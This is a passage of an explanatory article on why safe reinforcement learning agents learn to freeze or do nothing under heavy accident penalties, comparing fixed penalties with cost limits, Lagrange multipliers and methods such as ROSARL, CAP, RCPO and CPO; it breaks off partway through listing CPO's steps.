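# Freezing and inaction learned from heavy penalties in safe reinforcement learning

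## What it means for an agent to learn to do nothing

In reinforcement learning, an agent, which is a program that controls a robot or a simulated character, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent should also avoid falling, colliding with things or breaking rules, ideally during training as well as afterwards. These aims conflict because most tasks carry some risk, and doing nothing carries almost none. When designers penalize accidents heavily, the agent sometimes learns to stand still or move back and forth between two safe spots, which avoids accidents but leaves the task undone.

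### A robot that must cross a room

Suppose a wheeled robot has to cross a furnished room to a door on the far side without bumping into anything. At each time step, the agent controlling the robot receives the current state from its sensors (its position, its speed, the distance to the nearest chair), picks an action such as a turn or a push forward, and receives a number called the reward. The agent's rule for picking an action in each state is called the policy, written π, and is usually a neural network. During training, the policy normally assigns probabilities to actions and the agent picks one at random according to them. In front of a gap between two chairs, for example, it might go forward 70% of the time and turn away 30% of the time.

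One attempt, from the starting point until the robot reaches the door or runs out of time, is an episode. The return is the total reward that the agent collects in an episode, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ of its face value, so that

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose the door is worth 10 points, everything else is worth 0, and γ is 0.95. A robot that reaches the door in 20 steps earns 10 × 0.95²⁰, or about 3.6. If it takes 30 steps it earns about 2.1, and if it never leaves its starting point it earns 0. Training adjusts the policy π to raise the expected return J(π), which is the average of these discounted totals over many episodes. Discounting also gives penalties more weight relative to the goal, because they are usually nearer. A bump worth −10 that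 is two steps away counts for about −9, while the door 20 steps away counts for only 3.6.

### Penalties and costs

So far nothing discourages the robot from hitting the chairs. The simplest remedy is for the designer to add a penalty, a negative reward for each collision, to the task reward. The agent still maximises a single number, so the size of the penalty determines how it weighs reaching the door against hitting the chairs. *OptLayer* (2017) trained an agent in a two-dimensional simulation for 15,000 episodes, with four different collision penalties. With a penalty of −20, the agent never learned to avoid collisions. With −1,000, it collided less often, but the penalty also discouraged it from exploring.

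Ray, Achiam and Amodei explain in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* why the right penalty is hard to choose. A designer may know how safe the agent should be, but no formula converts that into a penalty, and nobody can check the choice without training the agent. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may fail to learn anything.

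They argue for keeping the two things apart. A cost is a separate count of unwanted events, for instance 1 for every step on which the robot touches a chair and 0 for every other step, and it never enters the reward. The expected total of these costs over an episode is J_C(π). The designer chooses a cost limit d, the highest expected cost per episode that is acceptable, and the learning problem becomes

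maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

This form is called a constrained Markov decision process. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) use it in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, and *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it too. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, which depend only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds costs and a limit on them.

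OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced a widely used set of simulated test tasks, explains the difference between a penalty and a limit with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and is fined for each collision. A designer who uses a penalty sets the fine and learns how often the car crashes only after training. With a limit, the designer sets an acceptable crash rate, and the training procedure raises or lowers the fine until the car meets it. This adjustable fine is called the Lagrange multiplier. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, so an agent could be in contact with something it should avoid for up to one step in forty on average.

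In the room example, suppose the robot can choose from three policies and collisions don't slow it down. The direct route earns 3.6 points and causes 0.4 collisions per episode on average. The detour earns 2.1 and causes 0.1, and staying put earns 0 and causes none. With a cost limit of 0.1 collisions per episode, the detour is the best policy allowed, regardless of how many points a collision is worth. To get the same result from a penalty, the designer has to set it between 5 and 21 points per collision. Below that range the direct route has the highest total, and above it staying put does.

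A do-nothing policy is any policy that avoids harm by not attempting the task, and the simplest example is staying put. Staying put almost always meets the cost limit, although in some Safety Gym tasks moving objects can run into a stationary robot. The limit therefore does not forbid inaction. In the constrained problem, the only disadvantage of inaction is its low return, which steers the agent away from it only if the agent can find another policy that has a higher return and stays within the limit.

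### Learning from one's own behaviour

An untrained policy acts roughly at random, and training improves it in small rounds. In policy gradient methods, the agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes. The algorithm uses that batch to estimate which small change to the network's weights would raise the expected return, makes the change, and repeats the process with fresh episodes. This makes actions more likely if they led to better returns than usual and less likely if they led to worse ones. For the simpler robots in Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues trained for 10 million steps in batches of 30,000, or about 330 rounds. In another family of methods, the agent estimates the return that will follow each action, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries one at random.

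The agent's only data is what its own behaviour produces. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) treats this as a basic difference from supervised learning, where the program receives a fixed set of examples labelled with the right answers. A classifier that does badly on pictures of cats is still given pictures of cats, but a robot that has stopped going near a gap between chairs gets no further information about the gap.

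Researchers studying human organisations knew about this problem before it appeared in robots. Denrell and March (2001) named it the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* and used it to explain why people and institutions appear averse to risk and change. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* explains that a learner that pursues options with positive estimates and avoids those with negative ones will correct its overestimates but not its underestimates.

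A single unlucky outcome can teach an agent to avoid a good option. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that driving through the gap between the chairs earns a reward of +10 nineteen times in twenty and −50 the twentieth time, for an average of +7. If the first attempt ends in a collision, the agent's estimate is −50, and if it keeps a plain average it needs six clean crossings to bring the estimate above zero. An agent that avoids everything with a negative estimate will never make those crossings. The opposite mistake gets corrected, because an agent that overestimates a dangerous gap keeps driving into it until the average falls. Denrell extends the argument to learners that try a bad-looking option less often instead of avoiding it altogether. This is closer to the usual case in reinforcement learning, where the agent keeps choosing some actions at random for a while and so still collects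 a little data on the option.

### Local and global optimum

An agent can also get stuck when its estimates are perfectly accurate. A policy is a global optimum if no other policy has a higher expected return. Here, a local optimum is a policy that any small change would make worse, although a very different policy would do better. Training changes the policy in small steps, so it tends to stop at either kind of optimum.

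The standard illustration is Continuous Mountain Car, a test problem with no accidents. A car sits in a valley with an engine too weak to drive straight up the hill, so it has to rock back and forth to gather speed. It receives 100 points at the goal and loses 0.1 × a² at every step, where a is its acceleration, between −1 and 1. A car that never accelerates scores 0. A car that pushes for 100 steps without reaching the goal scores −2.5 at half strength and −10 at full strength. Reaching the goal after 100 steps at full strength would score 90. Starting from a standstill, more effort therefore lowers the score until the car pushes hard enough, and with the right timing, to get over the hill.

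*GEP-PG* (2018) calls this reward deceptive, because learning by small steps succeeds only if the car reaches the goal soon enough for the 100 points to outweigh the incentive not to accelerate. In the experiments of *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (2019), the trained policies either drove the car to the goal or brought it to rest at the bottom of the valley. *Stochastic Policy Gradient Ascent in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2018) avoids the second outcome by starting training from a policy that already pushes the car, and that policy learned to solve the task in about 25,000 samples. Since the reward was the same throughout, the success of a different starting point is good evidence that the stationary car was in a local optimum.

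Doing nothing can also be the global optimum. In the room with a penalty above 21 points per collision, none of the three policies beats staying put, so a better learning algorithm would only learn to stay put sooner. An observer can't tell from the agent's inaction alone whether it is the global optimum or only a local one.

### The forms that inaction takes

The phenomenon is called freezing because some agents learn to stand still. The four-legged robot in *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) did this when the penalties on joint motion were high. An agent can also keep moving but get nowhere. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), Mani, Mai and colleagues observed an agent shuttling between two or three grid cells near its starting point. Other agents may stay in a safe area, as the room robot would if it drove freely on the bare half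 of the floor but never went among the chairs. Agents can also become reluctant to start. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a test of unwanted side effects, a penalty shortly after the start of each episode discouraged agents from starting new ones.

These behaviours all produce a low task return, but so do many other failures. Three room robots could all score 0 for different reasons. One parks, another wanders around the table without finding the door, and the third hits a chair in a version of the task where a collision ends the episode. Only the parked robot has learned to do nothing. Something like the third case happened in preliminary runs for *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), in which a robot arm had to move past pillars. When collisions ended the episode, the agent without the added safety term collapsed to a collision rate of 100 percent,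 so it failed completely without freezing.

Published averages can leave open whether an agent has learned to do nothing. Six of the Safety Gym tasks use Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot. On those tasks, a standard algorithm (PPO) with an adjustable penalty on cost had a final return that rounds to 0.0, on a scale where 1 is the return of PPO without any safety term. That return suggests freezing, but the agent's rate of unsafe contacts over the whole of training was still about 22 percent of the unrestricted agent's, and its final costs were on average slightly over the limit. Ray and colleagues conclude that the algorithms struggled to learn safe locomotion, which is a different problem from freezing. The contacts don't prove that Doggo was walking, however, because a robot that has stopped inside a hazard zone incurs cost on every step.

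To tell whether an agent has learned to do nothing, one has to look at how far it travels, how much of the space it covers, and whether its episodes end at the goal, in an accident or at the time limit. Mani and colleagues identified shuttling by counting the agent's visits to each cell during training. After an early period of wider exploration, the visits were concentrated in a few cells.

Researchers have offered five explanations of why agents learn to do nothing. The penalty may be too large for the reward on offer. Designers may be using a fixed penalty where they should set a limit on unsafe behavior instead. Failures early in training may make the agent more cautious than the danger warrants, or the penalties may arrive before the agent has learned the skill it needs to avoid them. Robots that work among people may freeze because they misjudge how those people will move. Researchers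 disagree about whether doing nothing is the best policy under the given rewards or a worse one that the learner got stuck on, whether adjustable multipliers prevent freezing or cause it, and whether exploration can get an agent moving again without causing more accidents.

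## The view that the penalty is set too high

If the penalty for accidents is so large that every attempt loses points on average, doing nothing is the global optimum, and an agent that learns to stand still has not made a mistake. People who hold this view therefore want the designer to change the penalty or reward values, and don't blame the learning algorithm.

### When an attempt is worth making

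Suppose an attempt at a task either succeeds and pays a reward R, or fails and costs a penalty P, while doing nothing pays 0. If p is the probability of failure, an attempt is worth on average

(1 − p)R − pP,

which is less than 0 whenever

P > (1 − p)R / p.

Suppose the reward for success, R, is 10. A novice that fails half the time (p = 0.5) does better to stay put if the penalty exceeds 10. An expert that fails once in fifty attempts (p = 0.02) should keep trying unless the penalty exceeds 490.

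A penalty of 100 lies between those two thresholds. An attempt is then worth 5 − 50 = −45 to the novice and 9.8 − 2 = +7.8 to the expert, so the expert keeps working and the novice stops, although the novice could only have become an expert by practising. A penalty of 1,000 stops both, because an attempt is then worth −495 to the novice and −10.2 to the expert. With that penalty, an agent has to succeed in about 99% of its attempts before trying is worthwhile.

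Some published reward schemes use much milder penalties. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) describes a maze task that gives an agent 10 points for reaching the target and deducts 10 for hitting an obstacle, so the agent could fail almost half the time and still gain on average by trying.

Deliberately raising the penalty can produce the predicted behaviour. *Trajectory First* (2025) sharply increased the collision penalties in a task where a robot has to press a button. Domino, an existing learning method, then produced policies that never touched the button and had returns near zero.

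Lowering a penalty that is too high does not always lead to a good compromise between performance and safety. *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, an article hosted by the software company Weights & Biases, reports results for a range of penalties in SafeLife, the test of unwanted side effects. When the task was to remove patterns from a grid, small penalties made little difference to performance or safety. Above a coefficient of about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, at first with no improvement in safety. At slightly higher penalties, side effects fell to almost nothing because the agents had given up the reward to stay safe. When the task was to create patterns, the agents trained at every penalty scored below a dummy that took no actions, under a scoring rule that weighs side effects heavily.

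### The smallest penalty that is enough

If too large a penalty causes freezing, the designer wants the smallest penalty that still keeps the agent safe. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) derived a value for this, which they call the Minmax penalty. They consider tasks in which every episode ends either at a goal or in an unsafe state, such as a collision. They call a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of an unsafe ending, regardless of the task reward.

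The idea behind the derivation is to compare a safe policy with a riskier one. Every ordinary reward lies between R_min and R_max. Let D, the diameter, be the longest expected time to the end of an episode, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. Taking risks can then gain the agent at most D(R_max − R_min) in ordinary reward. Let C, the controllability, be the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the chance of a safe ending, measured in the state where the difference is greatest. The riskier policy pays the penalty at least C more often, so the penalty outweighs the possible gain once its size reaches D(R_max − R_min)/C. Written as a reward, the Minmax penalty is

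min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C}.

In their smallest example, an agent loses 1 point per step and can reach the goal in two steps or an unsafe state in one. If the penalty for the unsafe state is no larger than the loss from an ordinary step, the agent goes straight there because it loses fewer points that way. Here R_min = −1, R_max = 0, D = 2 and C = 1, so the formula gives a penalty of −2, and with any harsher penalty the best policy is to go to the goal. When actions have less reliable effects, C is smaller and the penalty has to be larger.

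Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any penalty harsher than the Minmax penalty makes the optimal policy safe under every task reward within the given range. They also state that any milder penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, but this can't be true of every task, because the agent will take the safest route without any penalty if that route also earns the most reward. The Minmax penalty is therefore set for the worst case and may be well above what a particular task needs. The definition of C must also exclude pairs of equally safe policies. Otherwise, two safe routes around a table would make C zero and the penalty infinite.

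The assumption that matters most for freezing is that waiting forever is infinitely bad. The proof only compares policies that are sure to end the episode, so it leaves out the robot that never moves. In practice, episodes have time limits, and standing still until the limit may reduce the return only slightly. Suppose the expert from the earlier example can end its episode safely by parking. Attempting the task raises its chance of failure from 0 to 0.02 and gains at most 10 points, so the formula gives a penalty of 10/0.02 = 500. That is just above the threshold of 490, so the expert parks. A penalty large enough to make the safest policy optimal will make inaction optimal whenever inaction is safest.

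*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a sufficient penalty for agents that discount later rewards. After an accident, the agent stays in the unsafe state and loses C points at every step from then on (C here is the penalty itself). If an unsafe action leads to an accident within H steps for certain, the worst safe future beats the best unsafe one when

C > (R_max − R_min)/γᴴ − R_max.

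With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, a penalty of about 0.11 per step is enough. It can be this small because the accident is certain, whereas the expert in the earlier example faced only a 2% chance of one. Like the Minmax penalty, this result guarantees that the optimal policy takes safe actions, but standing still may be one of them.

D and C are rarely known, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues estimate the penalty during training. Most reinforcement learning algorithms already estimate the value of each state, which is the return expected from there. The method records the lowest and highest values seen so far and uses their difference as the penalty, with C set to 1. If the values range from −5 to 10, the penalty is 15. The penalty starts at zero and grows as the range widens, including when accidents lower the minimum. It can't shrink, so a few extreme value estimates early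 in training leave it permanently too high.

They first tested the learned penalty on a grid with a patch of lava, where random actions replaced a quarter of the agent's actions. Among fixed penalties between 0 and −5, the large ones slowed learning and the small ones produced unsafe policies, while the learned penalty balanced learning speed and safety well. They then used a Safety Gym task in which a robot drives to a goal among hazards, altered so that touching a hazard ended the episode. A standard algorithm and two methods with a cost limit of zero earned high returns but kept hitting hazards. The learned penalty greatly reduced the failure rate. Its returns were lower, but the recorded paths show that the robot still reached the goal, so it had not frozen.

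The result was worse in the original version of the task, where the robot can touch a hazard and carry on. The agent was still safer than the alternatives, but it struggled to earn reward. It receives the full penalty on every step inside a hazard, so ten steps bring ten times the penalty the theory assumes. Nangue Tasse and colleagues limit their claims to unsafe states that end the episode, and they describe the resulting policies as very risk-averse. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the method that keeps the same rule and adds no settings for the designer to tune.

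### Penalizing what the agent cannot predict

Designers can also set the penalty for uncertainty too high. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn to predict the results of their actions and plan with those predictions. The predictions may be wrong, so a plan that looks safe may be unsafe. The paper's method, CAP, adds κ × u to the predicted cost of each action, where u measures how uncertain the prediction is and κ is a weight. The planner then looks for the highest return among plans whose predicted cost, including this penalty, stays within the limit.

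Suppose a plan has a predicted cost of 100 and a total uncertainty of 20, and the limit is 152. With κ = 1 the inflated cost is 120 and the planner allows the plan, but with κ = 10 the inflated cost is 300 and the planner rejects it. The agent then collects no data on that plan, so the uncertainty stays high and the planner will probably reject the plan again.

After each episode, CAP adds α × (measured cost − limit) to κ, where α sets how fast κ changes and κ never goes below zero. If the measured cost was below the limit, κ falls and the planner can select less cautious plans.

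Ma and colleagues compared this rule with fixed weights in two simulations. In HalfCheetah, a running robot earns reward for moving forward, and its cost is its speed, with a limit of 152. In Car-Racing, a car earns reward for covering a track and is never allowed to skid. Training took about 100 episodes for the robot and 200 for the car.

| κ | HalfCheetah: return | HalfCheetah: cost | HalfCheetah: episodes over the limit | Car-Racing: return | Car-Racing: episodes over the limit |
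|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588.0 | 198.1 | 80.0 | 26.9 | 184.0 |
| 0.1 | 1,774.4 | 179.9 | 70.0 | 35.4 | 149.0 |
| 1 | 1,092.9 | 111.5 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 30.3 |
| 10 | −36.5 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 52.0 |
| Adaptive | 1,456.3 | 144.3 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 93.3 |

With κ = 10, the running robot learned nothing useful, and its return was below the −29.3 of a random policy. The cost in this task is speed, and the robot's cost of 5.4 was about a tenth of the random policy's 52.7, so it was almost standing still. With κ at 0 or 0.1, it ran well but broke the speed limit in most episodes.

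The adaptive rule did not beat every fixed weight on safety. On HalfCheetah, κ = 1 caused no violations, while the adaptive rule caused fewer than two and earned a third more return. On Car-Racing, the car skidded in three times as many episodes under the adaptive rule as under κ = 1, but it also drove much further. A beginner can't learn to steer there without occasionally losing grip. On the same track, a standard algorithm with an adjustable multiplier on cost ended up with a car that didn't move and a return of −3.2.

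### Counterweights in the reward

Instead of lowering the accident penalty, a designer can penalize inaction. Suppose the novice faces an accident penalty of 100 and now loses 45 points for standing still. Compared with standing still, success is then worth 55 and failure −55, so the novice breaks even at a failure rate of one half. With a slightly larger inaction penalty, it starts trying and crashes in half of its attempts. Penalizing inaction has the same effect on the choice as lowering the accident penalty and raising the reward for success. If the inaction penalty exceeds 100, even a certain crash is better than waiting. This can happen unintentionally when the inaction penalty builds up at every step and a crash ends the episode.

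Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) report a different kind of waiting in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*. They trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to reach a target 1 to 5 metres away within 6 seconds. The robot received its task reward only in the last second, based on how close it was to the target, and was penalised throughout for collisions, motor effort and abrupt movements.

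Legged robots are usually rewarded at every time step for matching a commanded speed, so they lose reward if they slow down before a gap. When the reward is given at the end of the episode instead, the robot can slow down, take a detour or pause without losing any task reward, provided it arrives on time. Trained this way, the ANYmal robot could cross gaps of up to 1.2 metres with a 95% success rate, compared with 0.65 metres when the same reward was given throughout the episode and 0.15 metres when the robot was trained to match a speed.

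The delay also led the robot to wait and then sprint. If walking incurs 10 points of penalties and the discount factor is 0.99, putting it off by 100 steps reduces their discounted total to 3.7, while the reward at the end stays the same. Rudin and colleagues therefore took away a point whenever the robot was moving at less than 0.1 metres per second and was more than half a metre from the target. A robot could avoid that penalty by pacing slowly up and down, and the penalty also applies when waiting is sensible, for instance while someone walks past.

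Giving the reward only at the end also makes learning harder, because the agent has to predict a reward that arrives late and only if it hasn't crashed. Some training runs failed when only the random seed changed. To get the robot started, Rudin and colleagues added a bonus for moving towards the target and removed it once the task reward reached half its maximum. If the reward period is too short, the robot learns to lean or jump at the target at the last moment, which would make a real robot fall.

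He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Agile But Safe*, used a narrower rule against stalling. Their four-legged robot lost 100 points for a collision and 20 for each step of stalling, so five steps of stalling lost it as many points as a collision. The robot was stalling only if it was stationary, more than 2 metres from the goal and facing well away from it. If it faced the goal, it could pause without this penalty, although it gave up a bonus of up to 10 points per step for speed. The robot reached 3.1 metres per second. For safety, He and colleagues trained a separate recovery policy to take over when a collision was likely, rather than relying on these point values.

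Rewards for movement can also encourage the wrong movement. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a car-like robot 500 points for escaping a dead end and deducts 500 for a crash. To discourage freezing, it adds a small reward for speed and turning in any direction. A robot that can turn on the spot could collect this reward by spinning. The inspection robot in *Sight Over Site* (2025) kept rotating in place until time ran out, even though a timeout carried a penalty. The remedy was a further penalty for staying in a small area for more than three steps in a row.

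Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained language-model agents for tasks such as customer service. They recommend penalizing specific bad actions but never a lack of progress, because an agent that loses points for each unproductive step can avoid the loss by taking no steps. This advice is compatible with the stalling penalties above, which a robot can't avoid by doing nothing because it keeps losing points for as long as it stands still.

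Li and Shi also trained agents with a penalty and no reward for finishing the task, and success fell to zero in every run. This is the case R = 0 in the formula at the start of this section, where any penalty makes inaction the best policy. When they kept the task reward and added a penalty for harmful commands on a benchmark of command-line tasks, harmful actions fell from 3.7 to 0.7 per episode and productive ones rose from about 4 to 13. This shows that a penalty need not make an agent passive. However, the agents solved only about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a penalty affects a capable agent.

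### One number for a beginner and an expert

The main objection to this view is that no fixed penalty may suit an agent throughout its training. The novice in the example needs a penalty below 10, or it will stop trying. Suppose the expert discovers a shortcut that earns a reward of 12 instead of 10, because it is quicker, but fails 10% of the time instead of 2%. With a penalty of P, the expected return is 9.8 − 0.02P for the careful route and 10.8 − 0.1P for the shortcut, so the expert takes the shortcut unless P is above 12.5. Any penalty low enough to keep the novice practising will therefore lead the expert to take the riskier route.

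CAP's results on small grid worlds support the same conclusion. Ma and colleagues generated 100 grid worlds at random and found that a given weight was too low for some and too high for others. The adaptive rule caused no violations in any of them and earned more reward than every fixed weight except zero, which caused the most violations.

Defenders of this view can reply that the penalty doesn't have to be fixed. ROSARL's penalty starts at zero and grows with the range of the agent's value estimates, CAP's weight follows the measured cost, and a designer can also introduce penalties gradually during training. But the range in ROSARL can widen without the agent becoming more skilled, so an agent that has many accidents early on could face a high penalty while it is still a novice.

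*Trajectory First* suggests that the size of the penalty may not be the only cause of inaction. In the button-pressing task, its method first searched for successful movements and then trained policies starting from them. Under the same raised penalties that had stopped Domino's policies from touching the button, all of the policies trained this way pressed it, though with lower returns than under the normal penalties. Pressing the button was therefore still worthwhile under the raised penalties, and Domino's policies did not learn to do it because of where their training began.

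## The view that penalties should be replaced by limits

Designers usually find it easier to say how many collisions they would tolerate than how many points to deduct for each one. Supporters of limits therefore want designers to set the limit and let the training procedure find the penalty, which it can lower again if the agent stops attempting the task.

### Choosing an outcome instead of a price

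A small difference in a fixed penalty can decide whether a robot learns to earn reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated four-legged robot that was rewarded for running in a wide circle but incurred costs outside a narrower safe zone. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot earned reward but incurred very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 it kept costs down but never learned to earn reward.

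A penalty that suits one robot may ruin another's performance. In *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) tried to keep the average motor torque of six simulated robots below 25 percent. A penalty coefficient of 0.1 left the four-legged Ant with a return of 1,012, compared with 1,313 without a penalty. The same coefficient cut the running robot HalfCheetah's return from 2,990 to about zero.

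A limit also defines when the robot is safe enough. In the room example, a fixed penalty of 30 points per collision makes the robot stay put to avoid the detour's 0.1 collisions per episode. With a limit of 0.1, it gains nothing by avoiding those collisions. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements generally have a point beyond which further reductions no longer make the system usefully safer.

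The designer still has to define the cost, and if the definition leaves something out, a robot that stays within its limit can still be dangerous. Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn cost functions from human judgments, as they already do with reward functions. They also expect costs to carry over better between tasks, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building.

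### How a limit becomes an adjustable penalty

Standard learning algorithms maximise a single number, so the designer has to combine the return and the limit into one expression. The usual choice is the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where the Lagrange multiplier λ is zero or more. Imagine an opponent who sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy's cost exceeds the limit, the opponent can push L down without end by raising λ. If the cost is within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, and L is simply the return. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return within the limit.

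Training reverses the order and fixes λ first. The term λd is then a constant, so the agent only has to maximise J(π) − λJ_C(π). This is an ordinary reward with a penalty of λ points per unit of cost, and any standard algorithm can train on it. The procedure then measures the cost and moves λ in the direction that lowers L. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C(π) − d), so with a step size η the rule is

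λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)).

This is dual ascent. Suppose that the limit in the room is 0.1, η is 2 and λ starts at zero. The robot takes the direct route, which causes 0.4 collisions, so λ rises by 0.6 per update. After nine updates it is 5.4, which is above the threshold of 5 at which the detour becomes the best policy. The detour causes exactly 0.1 collisions, so λ stays at 5.4. If λ starts at 30 instead, the robot stays put and λ falls by 0.2 per update. After 46 updates it drops below 21 and the detour becomes the best policy. With a fixed penalty of 30, staying put would have remained the best policy.

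This example assumes that the robot switches to the best policy as soon as λ changes. A real learner needs time, so λ has to change more slowly than the policy. Suppose η is 10 and the robot needs ten updates to learn the detour. λ passes 5 after two updates, but the robot keeps hitting chairs while it learns, and ten updates later λ is 36. By then staying put is the best policy. Tessler and colleagues rule this out in their convergence proof by requiring the multiplier's step size to become negligible compared with the policy's.

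Stooke and colleagues point out that when the multiplier is slow to adjust, the agent may break the limit many times before the penalty takes full effect, and they propose a rule that responds faster. In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) likewise warn that the Lagrangian method ensures safety only once training has converged.

### What happens to λ when the robot stands still

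Limits might cure freezing because the penalty weight λ falls whenever the agent's cost is below the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, as in Safety Gym, the step size is 0.035, and λ has climbed to 20. The agent now loses 20 points per unit of cost, so it stops moving and its cost drops to zero. Each update then changes λ by 0.035 × (0 − 25) = −0.875, and λ reaches zero after 23 updates. From then on, the agent trains on the task reward alone until its cost exceeds 25 again, but it still has to try moving to discover that the penalty is gone.

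Common code doesn't always follow the plain rule. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a safe reinforcement learning library, gives the same limit and step size, but the library updates λ with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients. While the cost stays at zero, Adam's steps settle at about 0.035, however far the cost is below the limit. λ then needs about 570 updates to fall from 20 to zero, but a whole Safety Gym run for the simpler robots had only about 330. Adam also slows the climb, so λ would need roughly as long to rise from SafePO's starting value of 0.001 to 20. The choice between Adam and the plain rule matters most if the designer starts λ high.

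*Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for another library, OmniSafe, gives the plain rule but lists the optimiser for λ as a setting. It also warns that a large starting value or step size may leave the agent with a low reward. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) uses the plain rule, with an optional ceiling on the multiplier. The penalty on a frozen agent may therefore take 23 updates or several hundred to vanish, depending on an implementation detail that the printed equation may not show.

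### Zero duality gap

Fixing λ first could change the answer as well as the method. For any λ, the highest value of L is at least as large as the best return within the limit. The duality gap is the difference between these two values when λ is chosen to make the highest value of L as small as possible. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that the gap is zero under certain conditions, even though the problem lacks convexity, which such results normally rely on.

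The room shows why this is plausible. Suppose the limit is 0.25 collisions per episode. Of the three policies, the detour has the highest return within the limit, 2.1. The highest L is smallest at λ = 5, where the direct route and the detour both give L = 2.85, leaving a gap of 0.75 above the detour's return. But a robot that takes each of these routes half the time averages 0.25 collisions and a return of 2.85, which closes the gap. The proof uses the same idea. For any two policies, there is a third that visits each state and takes each action there as often as the two do on average, so its return and cost are the averages of theirs.

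Limits and penalties therefore produce the same Pareto frontier, the set of policies for which return cannot rise without cost rising too. Except in ties like the one at λ = 5, the right fixed penalty can achieve whatever a limit can, but with a limit the designer doesn't have to find that penalty by hand.

The theorem requires bounded rewards and at least one policy whose cost is strictly below the limit. A policy of doing nothing usually meets the second condition, but not when the limit is zero. Extending the result to neural networks and to a practical algorithm requires two further assumptions, which are harder to satisfy.

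The network must be able to represent almost any distribution over actions in every state. Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks output only a mean action and sometimes a variance. A robot facing a chair might do well to swerve left or right with equal probability, but the mean of those actions is straight ahead. The bound on the loss from this limitation contains the factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

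The learner must also come within some fixed distance δ of the best policy for every value of λ. An agent stuck in a do-nothing local optimum may be very far from the best policy. In Continuous Mountain Car, the stationary car scores 0 when it could score 90, so δ would have to be at least 90 points, and the guarantee would be almost useless. The theorem assumes a learner that doesn't get badly stuck, so it doesn't show that dual ascent avoids freezing.

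Paternain and colleagues tested their algorithm on a small grid where an agent could reach its goal over a safe bridge or a shorter, unsafe one. When they computed the exact best policy for each λ, the gap effectively vanished. When they took a single policy gradient step instead, the gap shrank more slowly and only to near zero. The agent learned to use the safe bridge with both methods, but on this grid small steps were enough to find a good policy.

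### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

RCPO, the method of Tessler and colleagues, implements dual ascent by updating a critic, the policy and the penalty weight λ at different speeds. At each time step, it computes the penalised reward r − λc from the reward r and the cost c. The critic, a second network, learns to predict the discounted total of these penalised rewards, and it learns fastest. The policy changes more slowly, towards actions with high predicted totals. The weight λ changes slowest, based on the measured cost of whole episodes. The critic gives the policy less noisy feedback than whole-episode totals would, so the agent needs less experience.

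In the torque experiments, the penalty multiplier λ started at zero and training lasted a million steps. HalfCheetah, which had earned nothing with fixed coefficients of 0.1 and 100, reached a return of 1,547 at 26.7 percent torque, slightly over the limit. Tessler and colleagues say fixed penalties do worse because returns are low at the start of training, so a large penalty can lead the agent to ignore the reward and settle quickly in a local optimum. A multiplier that starts at zero and rises slowly gives the agent time to learn to run.

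The results for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, were less favourable. Without any penalty, the robot used 24.6 percent torque, already within the limit, and earned a reward of 3,364. With RCPO it earned 592 at 25.2 percent torque, less than the 824 it earned with a fixed penalty coefficient of 0.1.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to stay near the limit, and not only the last one. Their algorithm, CPO, repeats these steps:

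1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure its cost.
2. Estimate how small changes to the network's weights would affect the return and the cost.
3. Find the change with the largest predicted gain in return that keeps the predicted cost within the limit and the action probabilities close to the current ones. The changes that are small enough form the trust region.
4. If no change in the trust region would meet the limit, propose a recovery step that only lowers the cost.
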